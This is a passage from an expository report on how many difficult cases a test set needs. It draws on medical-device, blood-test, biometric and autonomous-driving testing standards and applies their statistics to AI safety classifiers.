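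Hard cases are also scarce, so a maker will be tempted to reuse them whenever it changes its product. Over repeated tests the software can become tuned to those images, even if nobody deliberately trains on them. FDA therefore encourages new test cases for new or modified software. A maker that does reuse cases should draw them at random from a growing collection, limit how often it uses each one and show developers only summary results. It should also report performance separately on reused and new cases. A better average result on the reused cases would be a warning sign that the software has become tuned to them.

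### When each cohort needs statistical power

Statistical power is the chance that a study will confirm a claim if the claim is true. FDA wants every study to have enough power for the claims the maker proposes. It doesn't ask for enough power in each cohort unless the maker proposes a specific claim about that cohort.

A maker that claims only that its software improves polyp detection overall needs enough polyps in total to show that improvement. It also needs to report an estimate and a confidence interval for small polyps, but the interval may be too wide to establish an improvement. To advertise that the software helps clinicians find small polyps, the maker needs enough small polyps to show that separately.

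A maker that tests several such claims needs to set a statistical adjustment in advance. If ten independent claims are all false and each has a 5% chance of being wrongly confirmed, the chance of confirming at least one is about 40%. Without an adjustment, the maker could divide its cases into many small groups and advertise the ones with good results.

This approach keeps studies affordable and stops companies from overclaiming. But it makes the amount of evidence depend on what a company wants to advertise, not on how dangerous a miss would be. A company that makes no claims about small polyps can include fewer of them in its tests, even if its software is worst at detecting them. The binding rule still requires enough cases for a confidence interval, which again raises the question of how wide that interval may be.

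FDA's guidance recommends that makers submit a statistical and clinical justification for the number of cases and ask FDA for comments on the plan before they start. It also recommends that they submit the data electronically, including lesion size, lesion type, disease stage and other characteristics. FDA could then recalculate the results for a subgroup that the maker had not singled out.

### Japan gives each aim its own test

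According to FDA's advice, a reader study works best with a realistic mix of cases, because the mix affects how people read the images, but measuring performance on rare cases requires far more of them than a realistic mix contains.

The *Review Point for Computer-Aided Diagnosis Program to Support Interpretation of Medical Images* (2023), from Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency, sets out what the agency's reviewers look for in software that marks suspected abnormalities. It separates two kinds of test. Tests of clinical utility measure whether doctors diagnose better with the product, and tests of clinical performance measure how well the software does on its own.

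The utility test is usually a reader study that imitates clinical practice, and PMDA expects makers to consider whether an unrealistic mix of patients would affect the result. In the standalone test, an unrealistic mix is not a concern, provided that the software's design does not take the mix into account. PMDA wants the standalone test to cover many variations. One stated purpose of the test is to find out how the software performs in rare cases, so that the maker can warn users where necessary.

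The separation works because the software usually analyses each image on its own, so showing it 50 rare tumours in a row doesn't change its results, though it might make a radiologist more alert. A maker can therefore collect as many rare cases as it can find and still measure performance on them fairly, as long as it reports each stratum separately.

The condition about the software's design would matter for a system that adjusts its threshold to the share of positive cases it has recently seen, or for a safety system that tracks a user's behaviour over several messages. In such systems, changing the mix of cases could change the decision on an individual case.

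PMDA allows a maker to prove clinical utility through standalone testing alone if published research or clinical guidelines supply a suitable performance target. A single test then has to serve both aims again. The maker has to match or beat the target on cases comparable to those used to set it, and a test set full of rare cases would make that comparison unfair. PMDA doesn't spell this out, but it would be sensible to leave the additional rare cases out of the main comparison and report the results on them separately.

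A realistic mix of cases depends on the product's role. PMDA gives the example of software that ignores findings doctors can easily see and supports only the detection of difficult ones. Because that product is intended only for hard cases, a test full of obvious findings would not show how well it works.

The review points list factors to vary in the test data for products built with machine learning. Medical factors include the severity of the disease, the type, number and location of abnormalities, and the patient's age and sex. Technical factors include the type of imaging and its settings. PMDA asks makers to plan their data collection around factors like these, but a maker can leave one out if it can explain why that factor does not affect the product.

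PMDA does not generally accept training data from many scanners as enough evidence that a maker's software can handle many scanners. Training on a kind of case makes good performance on it more likely, but only a test shows whether the training worked.

PMDA also expects makers to examine the individual cases in which a doctor's reading became worse with the software, look for patterns, and consider whether users need a warning. An average improvement can hide consistent harm in one type of case, for example if the software leads doctors to change correct readings wherever two organs overlap.

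### The UK asks for power on uncommon events

Disease is especially rare among the people examined in screening programmes, which check large numbers of apparently healthy people to find the few who are ill. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises on these programmes, funded a review of how to build test sets for AI in screening. The resulting paper, *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets* (Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues, 2022), makes 15 recommendations based on principles from 18 publications and the views of the committee's AI task group. These recommendations are expert advice and have no legal force.

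For breast screening, the paper recommends that the test set be large enough to include uncommon events, such as rare breast pathologies, and "be powered to identify AI capability in these cases". This goes further than FDA's guidance because the need for power in a subgroup depends on the subgroup's importance to screening rather than on what the maker claims. The paper gives no minimum number either, but recommends that developers present a formal sample size calculation.

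Chalkidou and colleagues cite earlier reviews of AI in medical imaging in which only two of 171 papers gave a sample size estimate. To show how large a sample can need to be, they describe a trial of three-dimensional breast imaging that did not involve AI. Its designers estimated that they would need 100,000 women to show a difference of one per 1,000 in cancers that appear between screening appointments.

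The usual way to get a realistic test set is to take everyone who comes in for imaging, or a random sample of them. A small sample will contain few cancers and perhaps no rare ones. The opposite approach is to pick patients with cancer and healthy people in convenient proportions. This tends to select clear examples of both, which leads to spectrum bias.

Chalkidou and colleagues suggest a hybrid approach in which the developer starts with everyone who attended screening over some period, then keeps every person with the disease and a random sample of those without it. This preserves the programme's mix of cancers, because nobody selects them for being typical or easy to see.

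Suppose 100,000 women attend a screening programme and 800 have cancer. The test set contains all 800 and 4,000 chosen at random from the other 99,200. If the software detects 680 of the cancers, its sensitivity is 85%. If it raises 200 false alarms among the 4,000 women without cancer, its specificity is 95%. Both are fair estimates for the whole programme.

In the test set, 680 of the 880 alarms (77%) are correct, but the share would be much lower in the programme. Each healthy woman in the test set represents about 25 in the programme, so the 200 false alarms would become about 4,960, and only about 12% of alarms would be correct. The developer can calculate this because it knows what fraction of healthy women it sampled, which it wouldn't know if it had picked them by hand.

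The healthy group covers a narrower range than it would if everyone were included, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. If one healthy woman in 2,000 has a harmless condition that the software misclassifies as cancer, the full programme contains about 50 of them and the sample about two. The hybrid design also doesn't increase the number of rare cancers. A type that makes up 1% of cancers would contribute eight cases, and a developer who needed more would have to collect them over a longer period or from more hospitals.

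### Cancers that screening missed

To keep "every person with the disease", a developer has to know who they are. The easy source is the screening record, but it lists only the cancers that radiologists found. The cancers they missed are likely to include many of the hardest cases.

Some of those missed cancers, called interval cancers, are found before the next screening appointment, for instance when a woman notices a lump. Chalkidou and colleagues recommend following up people with negative results to find these cancers, especially if the AI is meant to replace a human reader.

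Suppose that, of 1,000 cancers among women who attended screening, radiologists find 700 and the other 300 appear later. If the software marks 630 of the first group and 90 of the second, it detects 90% of the cancers that radiologists found but 72% of all the cancers.

| Cancers in the test set | Radiologists' sensitivity | Software's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 700 found at screening | 100% | 90% |
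| All 1,000 | 70% | 72% |

On the first test set, the radiologists cannot miss a cancer, because a cancer is included only if they found it. The software looks clearly worse, and its 90 additional finds would count as false alarms because those women are recorded as healthy. On the second set, the software is slightly ahead, and both score much lower than on the first.

Even with follow-up, the two groups of women get answers of different quality, because those with suspicious images have a biopsy while the others only wait to see whether cancer appears. Some interval cancers may also have been invisible or absent at the time of the scan, in which case no reader could have found them. Chalkidou and colleagues say that longer follow-up reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. It also takes time, and a company with a product to sell may not want to wait.

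The same problem arises for a safety classifier if the only harmful requests in its test set are those that an earlier classifier flagged. The set would then contain none of the requests that the earlier classifier missed.

Hard cases can also be missing from an archive for technical reasons. If a mammogram comes out blurred, staff take another, and the archive may keep only the final one. A test set from that archive would overstate the quality of the images the machine produces. Chalkidou and colleagues therefore want test sets to include images of mixed quality and developers to report how many images the AI could not analyse. They also advise against removing images on which experts disagree, because the remaining set would be too clear-cut, as happened in the antibody study.

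### Standards still in draft

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes technical standards for electrical and medical equipment, is working on more detailed requirements for testing software that analyses lung images. Voting on its draft, IEC 63524, *Artificial Intelligence enabled Medical Devices* (2025), closed on 26 December 2025. DIN's German catalogue entry, under the same title, lists the December 2025 edition as a draft standard.

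Annex A of the draft is normative, meaning its contents are part of the requirements. It covers how to prepare a test and report the results, with sections on the test set and sample size. According to its cover, the draft is subject to change and should not yet be used for reference.

The IEC draft and FDA define "stress test" differently, so if a maker reports that its software passed one, a buyer will need to ask which kind it was. IEC describes a test of "performance and robustness in case of extreme or abnormal input", meant to find errors and vulnerabilities. FDA's stress test uses difficult cases from the intended population. A small polyp on a normal scan would suit FDA's version, whereas a badly corrupted image might suit only IEC's. The two can overlap, since IEC notes that its stress samples may exist in the real world.

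A broader standard, IEC 63450, covers testing the AI component of medical devices. According to BSI's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices*, it applies to models that stay fixed and models that learn under the manufacturer's control, with an annex on those that keep learning in use. It reached the voting stage in 2026, and DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists a public comment period in Germany from 24 July to 24 September. The lung-imaging draft already refers to IEC 63450, so changes to that standard could affect the draft.

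In April 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum released a draft framework, N93, for managing the risks of AI-enabled devices throughout their life cycle. *IMDRF drafts framework on best practices for using AI in medical devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes it as an attempt to harmonise best practices. The consultancy Donawa says that the draft emphasises human oversight and that comments are due by 10 June 2026.

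## How do other testing standards set a minimum?

The American imaging rule calls for a "sufficient number" of cases without giving a figure. European law on blood tests sets how many specimens from recently infected people a maker of HIV tests must include, and how many the product may miss. Standards for fingerprint and face recognition count by type of attack. Standards for self-driving cars mostly call for an argument that the testing covered enough situations.

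### Blood from the first weeks of an HIV infection

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) covers tests for blood groups and for infections such as HIV and hepatitis. These tests belong to class D, the highest of the EU's four risk classes for laboratory tests. The regulation has applied since 25 July 2024. The European Commission explains on its page about such rules that makers must follow them or show that their own solution is at least as safe and performs at least as well.

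Many HIV tests look for antibodies, which the body takes weeks to produce, so they can miss recent infections. Seroconversion is the stage at which antibodies become detectable. To measure how early a test detects an infection, makers use seroconversion panels, each a series of blood samples from one person. A panel should start with a negative sample and continue with samples taken at short intervals.

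The regulation defines two kinds of specimen from this period, both containing the virus's genetic material or p24, one of its proteins. First-line antibody tests give a positive result on a "seroconversion HIV specimen" but not on an "early seroconversion HIV specimen". The table gives the minimums for a first-line laboratory test for HIV antibodies.

| Specimens | Minimum number | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
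| HIV-1 positive | 400, including 40 of subtypes other than B and at least 3 of every available subtype | All detected |
| HIV-2 positive | 100 | All detected |
| Seroconversion panels | 30 | Sensitivity at the state of the art, and all "seroconversion HIV specimens" detected |
| Early seroconversion specimens | 40 | Sensitivity at the state of the art |
| Unselected blood donors | 5,000 | Specificity of at least 99.5% |
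| Hospital patients | 200 | No percentage, but the maker must identify any limitations |
| Specimens likely to cause false alarms | 100 | No percentage |

An antibody test can hardly be required to detect every early specimen, because these are by definition specimens that antibody tests do not recognise. The pass mark is therefore relative, and the maker compares its product directly with a state-of-the-art product already on the European market. This standard rises as products improve, but it does not guarantee that any product detects a particular share of early infections.

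Rules for other infections follow a similar pattern. A general COVID-19 antibody test must detect at least 90% of infections in specimens taken more than 21 days after symptoms began, but once the maker includes earlier specimens, overall sensitivity only has to match that of the comparison product. Tests for cytomegalovirus, a common herpes virus, must detect 99% of confirmable past infections, but their overall sensitivity, including recent infections, only has to match a competitor's.

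Larger minimums also give much stronger evidence of a test's sensitivity. If a test detects all 500 ordinary positive specimens, its true sensitivity on such specimens is probably at least 99.3%. If it detects all three specimens of a rare subtype, its true sensitivity on that subtype could be as low as 29%. Three specimens are enough to show that the maker included the subtype and that the test can detect at least some cases of it, but far too few to put a tight limit on the failure rate.

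The last row of the table covers hard negatives, which for a safety classifier would be harmless requests that look harmful. In blood testing, they include specimens from pregnant women, recently vaccinated people and patients infected with related viruses. The maker of a rapid test needs 200 specimens from pregnant women and 100 other hard negatives. An ordinary sample of donors might contain few such people, so good specificity among donors would be little evidence of how the test performs on them.

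### Weak samples and the limit of detection

For other HIV tests, which detect the virus's genetic material, the European Commission sets a minimum for weak samples. The maker has to find the concentration at which 95% of test runs are positive, then test at least 100 specimens at three times that concentration. At least 99% of them must test positive.

The aim is to measure how often the whole process fails when staff follow the instructions. A product passes if it misses at most one of 100 specimens. A product with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 74% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 3% has about a 19% chance. The rule would catch most products that fail often, but 100 specimens are too few to reliably distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% one.

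The samples' strength depends on the product's own limit of detection. If one product needs ten times as much virus as another to give a positive result, its 100 "weak" specimens will also contain ten times as much virus. The requirement therefore measures how reliable a product is near its own limit, but not which product can detect smaller amounts of virus. For some other tests, the regulation also sets an absolute limit. A p24 test, for example, must detect 2 international units per millilitre or less.

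Weak results are also hard for people to read. Makers of HIV self-tests must have at least 100 members of the public interpret results that range from negative to clearly positive, with a higher proportion close to the limit. This requirement increases the share of hard cases, because a user can misread a faint line even when the chemistry worked.

One rule for hepatitis B requires test makers to include specimens that an earlier test got wrong. It applies to confirmatory tests, which laboratories use to check positive results from a first-line test. The maker must include at least 10 specimens that a first-line test wrongly called positive, as far as they are available, and the confirmatory test must not repeat any of those mistakes. FDA's warning about imaging software concerned cases chosen by the performance of the product under test, whereas these specimens are chosen by the mistakes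 of an earlier product, which the confirmatory test is meant to correct.

### When nobody can find enough specimens

A fixed minimum is hard to meet if the cases are rare. For a first-line hepatitis C antibody test, the regulation requires more than 20 specimens each of genotypes (genetic types) 1 to 4, and more than five each of genotypes 5 and 6. For a test that detects a protein of the virus itself, it requires at least 25 specimens from people who have the virus but no antibodies yet, covering genotypes 1 to 6.

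MedTech Europe, a trade association, objected to the draft rules. According to MedTech Dive, it called genotype 6 specimens without antibodies "apparently impossible to obtain" and said that genotypes 4 and 5 seemed to be unavailable too. It warned that the shortage could interrupt the supply of tests, and asked the Commission to require only genotypes 1 to 3 and accept the others where makers could get them. The association represents companies that would have to pay for the specimens, but the scarcity is plausible because the specimens must be taken during a short stage of infection with an uncommon genotype.

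The Commission kept all six genotypes and its draft's provision that lets the maker of an antigen test justify leaving out a genotype it cannot obtain. The justification at least records that the maker did not test that genotype, but it doesn't show how the product performs on it. The association raised a similar objection about rare mutant specimens for hepatitis B, and the Commission changed only a phrase in that section.

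For genetic tests, the regulation lets makers replace samples of rare HIV subtypes with substitutes such as virus grown in cell culture or laboratory-made copies of its genetic sequence. These can show whether the test detects the sequence, but they may lack some of the things that make a patient's blood harder to test. The equivalent for a safety classifier would be artificial examples of a rare kind of request.

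Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease, is so rare that the regulation has a separate rule for small samples. The maker of a vCJD test must try it on at least 10 specimens from patients and detect 90% of them. If fewer than 10 are available, the maker must test all of them, with a minimum of six, and miss no more than one.

This exception lowers the standard of evidence substantially. Suppose a test detects only 70% of cases. It has about a 15% chance of detecting at least nine out of 10, but a 42% chance of detecting at least five out of six. A weak product is thus nearly three times as likely to pass when specimens are scarcest. The exception is defensible because the alternative might be to have no approved test at all, but passing with six specimens is much weaker evidence than the word "passed" implies.

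A proposed revision would keep these minimums. The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2024) would add rules for seven more infections or groups of parasites, including malaria, dengue and Zika, with a two-year transition. Its annex changes the reference material for p24 tests and some of the wording on HIV, but keeps the numbers of seroconversion panels and early specimens, the 25 antibody-negative hepatitis C specimens, and the option to justify a missing genotype. In April 2026, the Commission's list of adopted specifications still contained only the 2022 regulation.

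### A quarter of the positives should be weak

FDA also recommended a share of hard cases when it reviewed COVID-19 tests for emergency use. Its non-binding *Template for Developers of Molecular Diagnostic Tests* suggests testing at least 30 positive and 30 negative samples from patients with suspected COVID-19, with a low viral load in about 25% of the positives.

FDA defines a low viral load by cycle threshold, or Ct, which is the number of copying cycles a PCR test needs to produce a detectable signal. Each cycle roughly doubles the virus's genetic material, so samples with less virus need more cycles. A sample counts as a low positive if its Ct on an established comparison test is within 3 of the average Ct at that test's limit of detection. This includes samples with up to about eight times as much virus as a sample at that limit.

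A new test should agree with the comparison test on at least 95% of the positives. With 30 positives, it can miss only one. The share of low positives then makes a great difference to which products pass. Consider an imaginary test that detects every strong positive but only half of the weak ones:

| Low positives among 30 positives | Chance that the test passes |
|---|---|
| 3 (10%) | 50% |
| 6 (20%) | 11% |
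| 8 (about 25%) | 4% |

The pass mark and the product are the same in all three rows. If a rule fixed only the total number of positives and the pass mark, a developer could make a poor test more likely to pass by choosing easier samples. However, the recommended set is too small to measure performance on weak samples precisely. If the test misses one of the eight weak samples, its true sensitivity on such samples could be anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%.

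For tests meant to screen people without symptoms, FDA adds a requirement about precision. The test should detect at least 95% of the positives, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval should be above 76%. The study should include at least 20 consecutive positives and 100 consecutive negatives. Under one common method of calculating the interval, detecting 19 of 20 positives gives a lower end of 76.4%, so the minimum sample can just meet the target.

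FDA sometimes asks developers to test only the hardest kind of sample. For common nose and throat samples, it recommends measuring the limit of detection with swabs from the nasopharynx, the area behind the nose, because it considers these the most challenging. Good results on these swabs can then support using the test on other upper-respiratory samples. This saves work, but it depends on these swabs being the hardest sample type for every product.

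The virus also changes, so a test set can go out of date. FDA recommends that developers check for new variants at least once a month. A mutation needs attention if it appears in more than 5% of a collection of at least 2,000 recent sequences, or if credible reports suggest that a variant poses a greater risk to public health. If the mutation affects a part of the virus that the test relies on, the developer should test samples containing that mutation.

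### Four descriptions of a "low positive"

The current template is clearer than the advice developers had earlier in the pandemic. In FDA Law Blog's *Shhh! It's a Secret!* (2021), lawyers who advise companies on FDA applications complained that the agency's templates described low positives in four different ways:

- In the PCR template for commercial makers, they were samples containing less than twice the virus at the limit of detection.
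- The template for tests used outside laboratories gave a range of 1.5 to 2 times that limit.
- The PCR template for laboratories referred to samples near the test's cut-off.
- The template for antigen tests, which detect viral proteins, used a PCR result with a Ct above 30.

According to the blog, FDA's reviewers used none of these for PCR tests and instead told individual companies that a low positive was a sample within 3 Ct of the comparison test's limit. They also required low positives to make up at least 20% of the positives, a figure missing from the published PCR templates. The antigen template gave a share of 10–20%, so a company could follow it and still fall short of 20%.

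The definitions differ mainly in which system they use to measure difficulty. The PCR templates read most naturally as referring to the new product's limit of detection, but reviewers used an established product's limit. If the new product needs much more virus than the established one to give a positive result, a sample that is weak by the new product's limit may be strong by the reviewers' standard. A company could therefore have many hard cases under one definition and almost none under the other.

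According to the blog, the new definition puts developers at a disadvantage if they pick a more sensitive comparison test, because the samples that count as weak will contain less virus and their own products will miss more of them. FDA limited developers' ability to gain from an insensitive comparison test by asking for a highly sensitive one. But the agency did not publish the sensitivity threshold it had in mind, which ruled out at least 17 PCR tests, also according to the blog.

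The account comes from the companies' lawyers, who described conversations between the companies and FDA, so it may leave out FDA's reasons. The later template supports part of the account, because it includes the 3 Ct definition that reviewers had reportedly been using. The template also raises the recommended share of low positives to about 25%. The episode shows that even a measurable kind of difficulty needs a written definition that specifies which system's limit applies.

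### Fake fingers and faces

In biometrics, hard cases are often attacks, such as holding a photograph up to a face-recognition system or pressing a silicone copy of another person's fingerprint onto a sensor. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing defences against such attacks, calls the object used in an attack a presentation attack instrument. It groups instruments made by the same method into a "species", such as printed photographs or gelatine fingers.

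For each species, the tester calculates an error rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that the system wrongly accepts as genuine. To summarise the results for attacks of a given level of difficulty, the tester reports the highest of these rates instead of their average.

Suppose a laboratory tries 10 kinds of fake finger 100 times each. The system rejects every fake of nine kinds but accepts 40 of the 100 gelatine fingers. The average error rate is 4%, and the worst rate for any one kind is 40%. An attacker who knows about the weakness will use gelatine every time, so 40% is the better measure of the risk. Averaging would also let a maker improve its score by adding more kinds of fake that the system already rejects.

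The standard gives laboratories a common way to test and report, but it sets no pass mark. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops ways to log in without passwords, sets one for its certification scheme. An accredited laboratory tries a required number of attack species, which FIDO grades by the time, skill and equipment an attacker would need. The system has to stay below the permitted error rate on each species, so good results against photographs can't make up for a weakness against masks.

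A worst-case rule needs enough attempts with every species, because with few attempts the worst result may be mostly bad luck. If a system accepts 5% of attacks with each of 10 species and the laboratory makes only 20 attempts per species, there is a better than even chance that at least one species will show an error rate of 15% or more. A small sample can also hide a real weakness if the system happens to reject every attempt with a species that often succeeds.

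A worst-case rule also does not cover species that the laboratory never tried. A new mask material or a new way to insert a fake video could work far better than anything on the list. The reported maximum is the worst result found so far, and the list has to change as attackers learn.

The same rule would suit a safety classifier that faces jailbreaks, since people can copy and reuse a successful one. It fits ordinary hard cases less well. Users who express distress indirectly, for example, are not trying to defeat the classifier, so the number of messages it will miss also depends on how common each kind is.

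### Driving and the problem of quiet miles

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to test their safety by counting crashes. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

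Testing for less serious events takes fewer miles because they happen more often. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 77 injuries per 100 million miles, about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. But a car that avoids minor injuries could still have a rare fault that kills people. And a developer that changes the software during those 12.5 years can't assume that the earlier miles apply to the new version.

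Most miles are also uneventful. A developer can learn nothing about how a car responds to a child stepping out from behind a bus from hours of driving on a clear motorway. The calculation strengthened the case for choosing situations to test, in simulation or on a track, instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. A developer can repeat the situation with the child thousands of times with different speeds, distances and lighting. But to estimate a crash rate from the results, the developer also needs to know how often each situation occurs on the road, just as estimating overall recall requires knowing the case mix.

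ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise even when no part has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. In the standard, a "triggering condition" is a condition in a scenario, such as low sun, that sets off hazardous behaviour. A scenario with a triggering condition is close to what this report calls a hard case.

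The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For known hazardous scenarios, the developer analyses the triggering conditions, improves the system or restricts its use, and tests whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer has to search for unknown ones, for example by driving on varied roads for long periods, generating random combinations in simulation or studying incidents from vehicles already in use. Once the developer finds a hazardous scenario, it can treat that scenario as known.

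No test can show how many scenarios remain unknown. Under ISO 21448, developers therefore set and justify their own acceptance criteria and a validation target, such as a distance to drive without a certain kind of incident. The standard doesn't prescribe one number of triggering conditions or miles for all vehicles.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also leaves the number of tests to the developer. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer has to define the vehicle's operating conditions, argue that the hazards it has identified and its tests cover those conditions, and watch for surprises after release. An assessor can reject a poor argument, but two developers could reasonably present very different numbers of tests.

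The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, is more specific about scenarios. It lists manoeuvres and situations, such as changing lanes and crossing junctions, that the assessment must consider where they are relevant to the vehicle's operating conditions. The manufacturer must add scenarios that its own analysis shows to be relevant. The regulation also gives an indicative overall safety target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Demonstrating this by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, so in practice manufacturers also need other evidence.

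### Why do some fields set numbers?

| Field or standard | How it defines difficulty | Minimum | Pass rule | Unlisted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV tests, European Commission | Stage of infection, subtype, concentration | Fixed counts, such as 40 early specimens | All detected, a fixed percentage, or equal to the state of the art | General duty to reflect different stages, subtypes and mutants |
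| COVID-19 PCR tests, FDA | Ct compared with an established test | About 25% of at least 30 positives | At least 95% agreement overall | Monthly checks for new variants |
| Imaging software, US rule | Important cohorts | "Sufficient number" | Confidence interval for each cohort, with no maximum width | No set method |
| Biometric attacks, ISO/IEC 30107-3 and FIDO | Type of fake and effort needed to make it | Number of attack species, under FIDO | Every species below FIDO's limit | The list needs updating |
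| Driving, ISO 21448 | Triggering conditions | Target set by the developer | Remaining risk acceptable | Active search for unknown scenarios |
| Driving, UL 4600 | Hazards within the operating conditions | No fixed count | Convincing safety case | Monitoring for surprises in use |
| Driving, EU 2022/1426 | Listed situations plus the maker's analysis | All relevant listed scenarios | Safety requirements met | Manufacturer must add relevant scenarios |

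Some fields may set minimum numbers of hard cases because they can measure difficulty independently of the product being tested. A laboratory can measure how much virus a sample contains or record how many days have passed since symptoms began. There is no comparable way to measure the difficulty of a traffic scene or a veiled threat.

The blood-test rules fit this explanation well, and so does one driving rule. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane. When another vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if enough time remains before impact. For a car closing at 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, subject to conditions such as how long the other vehicle's movement was visible. Driving regulators can therefore set a precise limit when a scenario's difficulty can be measured.

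Although developers can measure a tumour in millimetres, the American rule on imaging sets no minimum number of small tumours, probably because it has to cover several diseases at once. The European Commission, by contrast, could write a separate table for each infection.

A minimum doesn't always require a scale of difficulty. The hepatitis C rules require a number of specimens for each genotype, although genotypes have no natural order from easy to hard. FIDO can likewise require several types of attack. For these minimums, testers only need to agree on which category a case belongs to and be able to obtain or make enough examples. The dispute over genotype 6 arose because testers could agree on the category but couldn't find enough specimens.

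A measurable scale therefore makes a minimum easier to set, especially for borderline amounts, but a minimum can also be based on a stable list of categories. A safety team could require 100 harmful requests in each known style of disguise without knowing which style is hardest to detect. Its list would be less stable than a list of virus genotypes, because people can quickly invent new disguises. The team would need both fixed counts, like those in the blood-test rules, and a continuing search for new styles, like the one ISO 21448 requires for new hazards.

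## How many hard cases are enough?

A safety team has to decide how high a failure rate it can accept before it can work out how many hard cases it needs. If it picks a round number, such as 100 harmful requests in each known style of disguise, and its classifier catches all 100 in one style, the team can be 95% confident that the classifier misses fewer than 3% of such requests. That limit may be low enough for mild insults but far too high for requests about nerve agents.

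### A test with no failures

Suppose a classifier misses a share *p* of the harmful requests in a stratum. If the test cases are a random sample of those requests, the classifier has a probability of 1 − *p* of catching each one and (1 − *p*)ⁿ of catching all *n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the tester needs so many cases that a classifier with that failure rate would catch them all at most 5% of the time:

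(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a failure rate of 5%, the formula gives 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, so the tester needs 59 cases.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

For small failure rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the formula shortens to *n* ≈ 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works in reverse, so after 200 requests without a miss, the failure rate is probably below 3/200, or 1.5%.

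These limits are one-sided because the tester cares only whether the failure rate is too high. The earlier interval for a MagicSchool judge, which showed that its recall could be as low as 73.5% after 12 perfect results, was two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Under that stricter convention, the tester needs 72 cases instead of 59.

The formula doesn't help with choosing *p*. A service that receives 20,000 veiled messages about suicide a year could have a failure rate below 5% and still miss almost 1,000 of them. With a rate below 0.1% it would miss fewer than 20, but showing that the rate is that low would take about 50 times as many test cases.

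Even a good classifier can fail a test that allows no misses. One that misses 1% of requests has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 cases in a 59-case test. The tester can instead use more cases and allow a few misses. With 124 cases and at most two misses allowed, the same classifier passes 87% of the time, while one that misses 5% of requests still passes no more than 5% of the time.

The tester has to fix the number of requests and the number of misses allowed beforehand. Suppose a team tests 59 requests, sees one miss, adds 34 more to reach 93 and sees no further misses. This gives the classifier two chances to pass, although the table seems to allow it. A classifier that misses 5% of requests would then pass about 7.5% of the time. In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*, the FDA statisticians Chen, Lu and Simonetti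 (2023) describe the usual safeguard, which is to write down the analysis plan in advance and compare the confidence limit with a performance goal set at the same time. They also suggest planning for statistical power of, for example, 80%.

The number of hard cases can also shrink unnoticed. Medical AI products often discard poor-quality images before analysing them, and Chen and colleagues warn that some of these images may be good but difficult. They recommend a worst-case calculation that counts every discarded case as a failure. A safety classifier might similarly time out or return no verdict on long, convoluted requests. If that happens on three of 59 hard requests and the classifier catches the other 56, the worst-case limit on its failure rate rises from 5% to about 13%.

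### Measuring a failure rate

After a test with no failures, the true failure rate could be just below the limit or close to zero. A tester who wants to estimate the rate needs to see some failures. Researchers in speaker recognition (identifying people by their voices) use a rule of thumb, the "rule of 30". After at least 30 errors, a tester can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. For example, if the observed rate is 5%, the true rate is probably between 3.5% and 6.5%.

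The rule follows from how much counts vary by chance. A count of 30 rare, independent errors has a standard error of about √30, or 5.5, which is 18% of 30. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction, or about 30% of the count.

At a failure rate of 5%, a tester would expect to need 600 cases to see 30 failures. At 1% they would need 3,000, and at 0.1% they would need 30,000. Each of these numbers is about ten times the number of cases needed to rule out the same rate with a test that finds no failures.

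Measuring a classifier's failure rate takes far fewer cases when the classifier does badly. The imaginary classifier that caught 60% of hard requests would produce 30 failures in about 75 cases, and its failure rate would probably lie between 31% and 49%. A small set of hard cases can therefore reveal a serious weakness, but showing that the weakness has gone requires many more cases.

### Twelve styles of disguise

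The formula applies to one stratum at a time. A team that has identified twelve styles of disguise needs 59 requests in each, or 708 in total, to bound every failure rate below 5%. If it can find only 20 requests in one style, extra examples of the others won't make up for the shortage. (Whether the twelve styles are the right ones is a separate matter.)

Twelve bounds also mean twelve chances of a misleading result, the same problem device makers face when they test several claims. A classifier that misses exactly 5% of requests in every style has about a 45% chance of catching every test request in at least one style, and the developer would then publish a false bound.

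The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% risk equally among the twelve bounds, so each may be wrong 0.42% of the time. Each style then needs ln(0.05/12) / ln(0.95) cases, which rounds up to 107. With 1,284 cases in total, the developer can be 95% confident that all twelve bounds hold.

The correction isn't needed if the classifier must pass in every style before release, just as FIDO applies its limit to every type of fake finger or face. A classifier that misses 5% or more of requests in some style has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that style, however well it does on the others. So 708 cases are enough to keep the risk of wrongly approving such a classifier to at most 5%.

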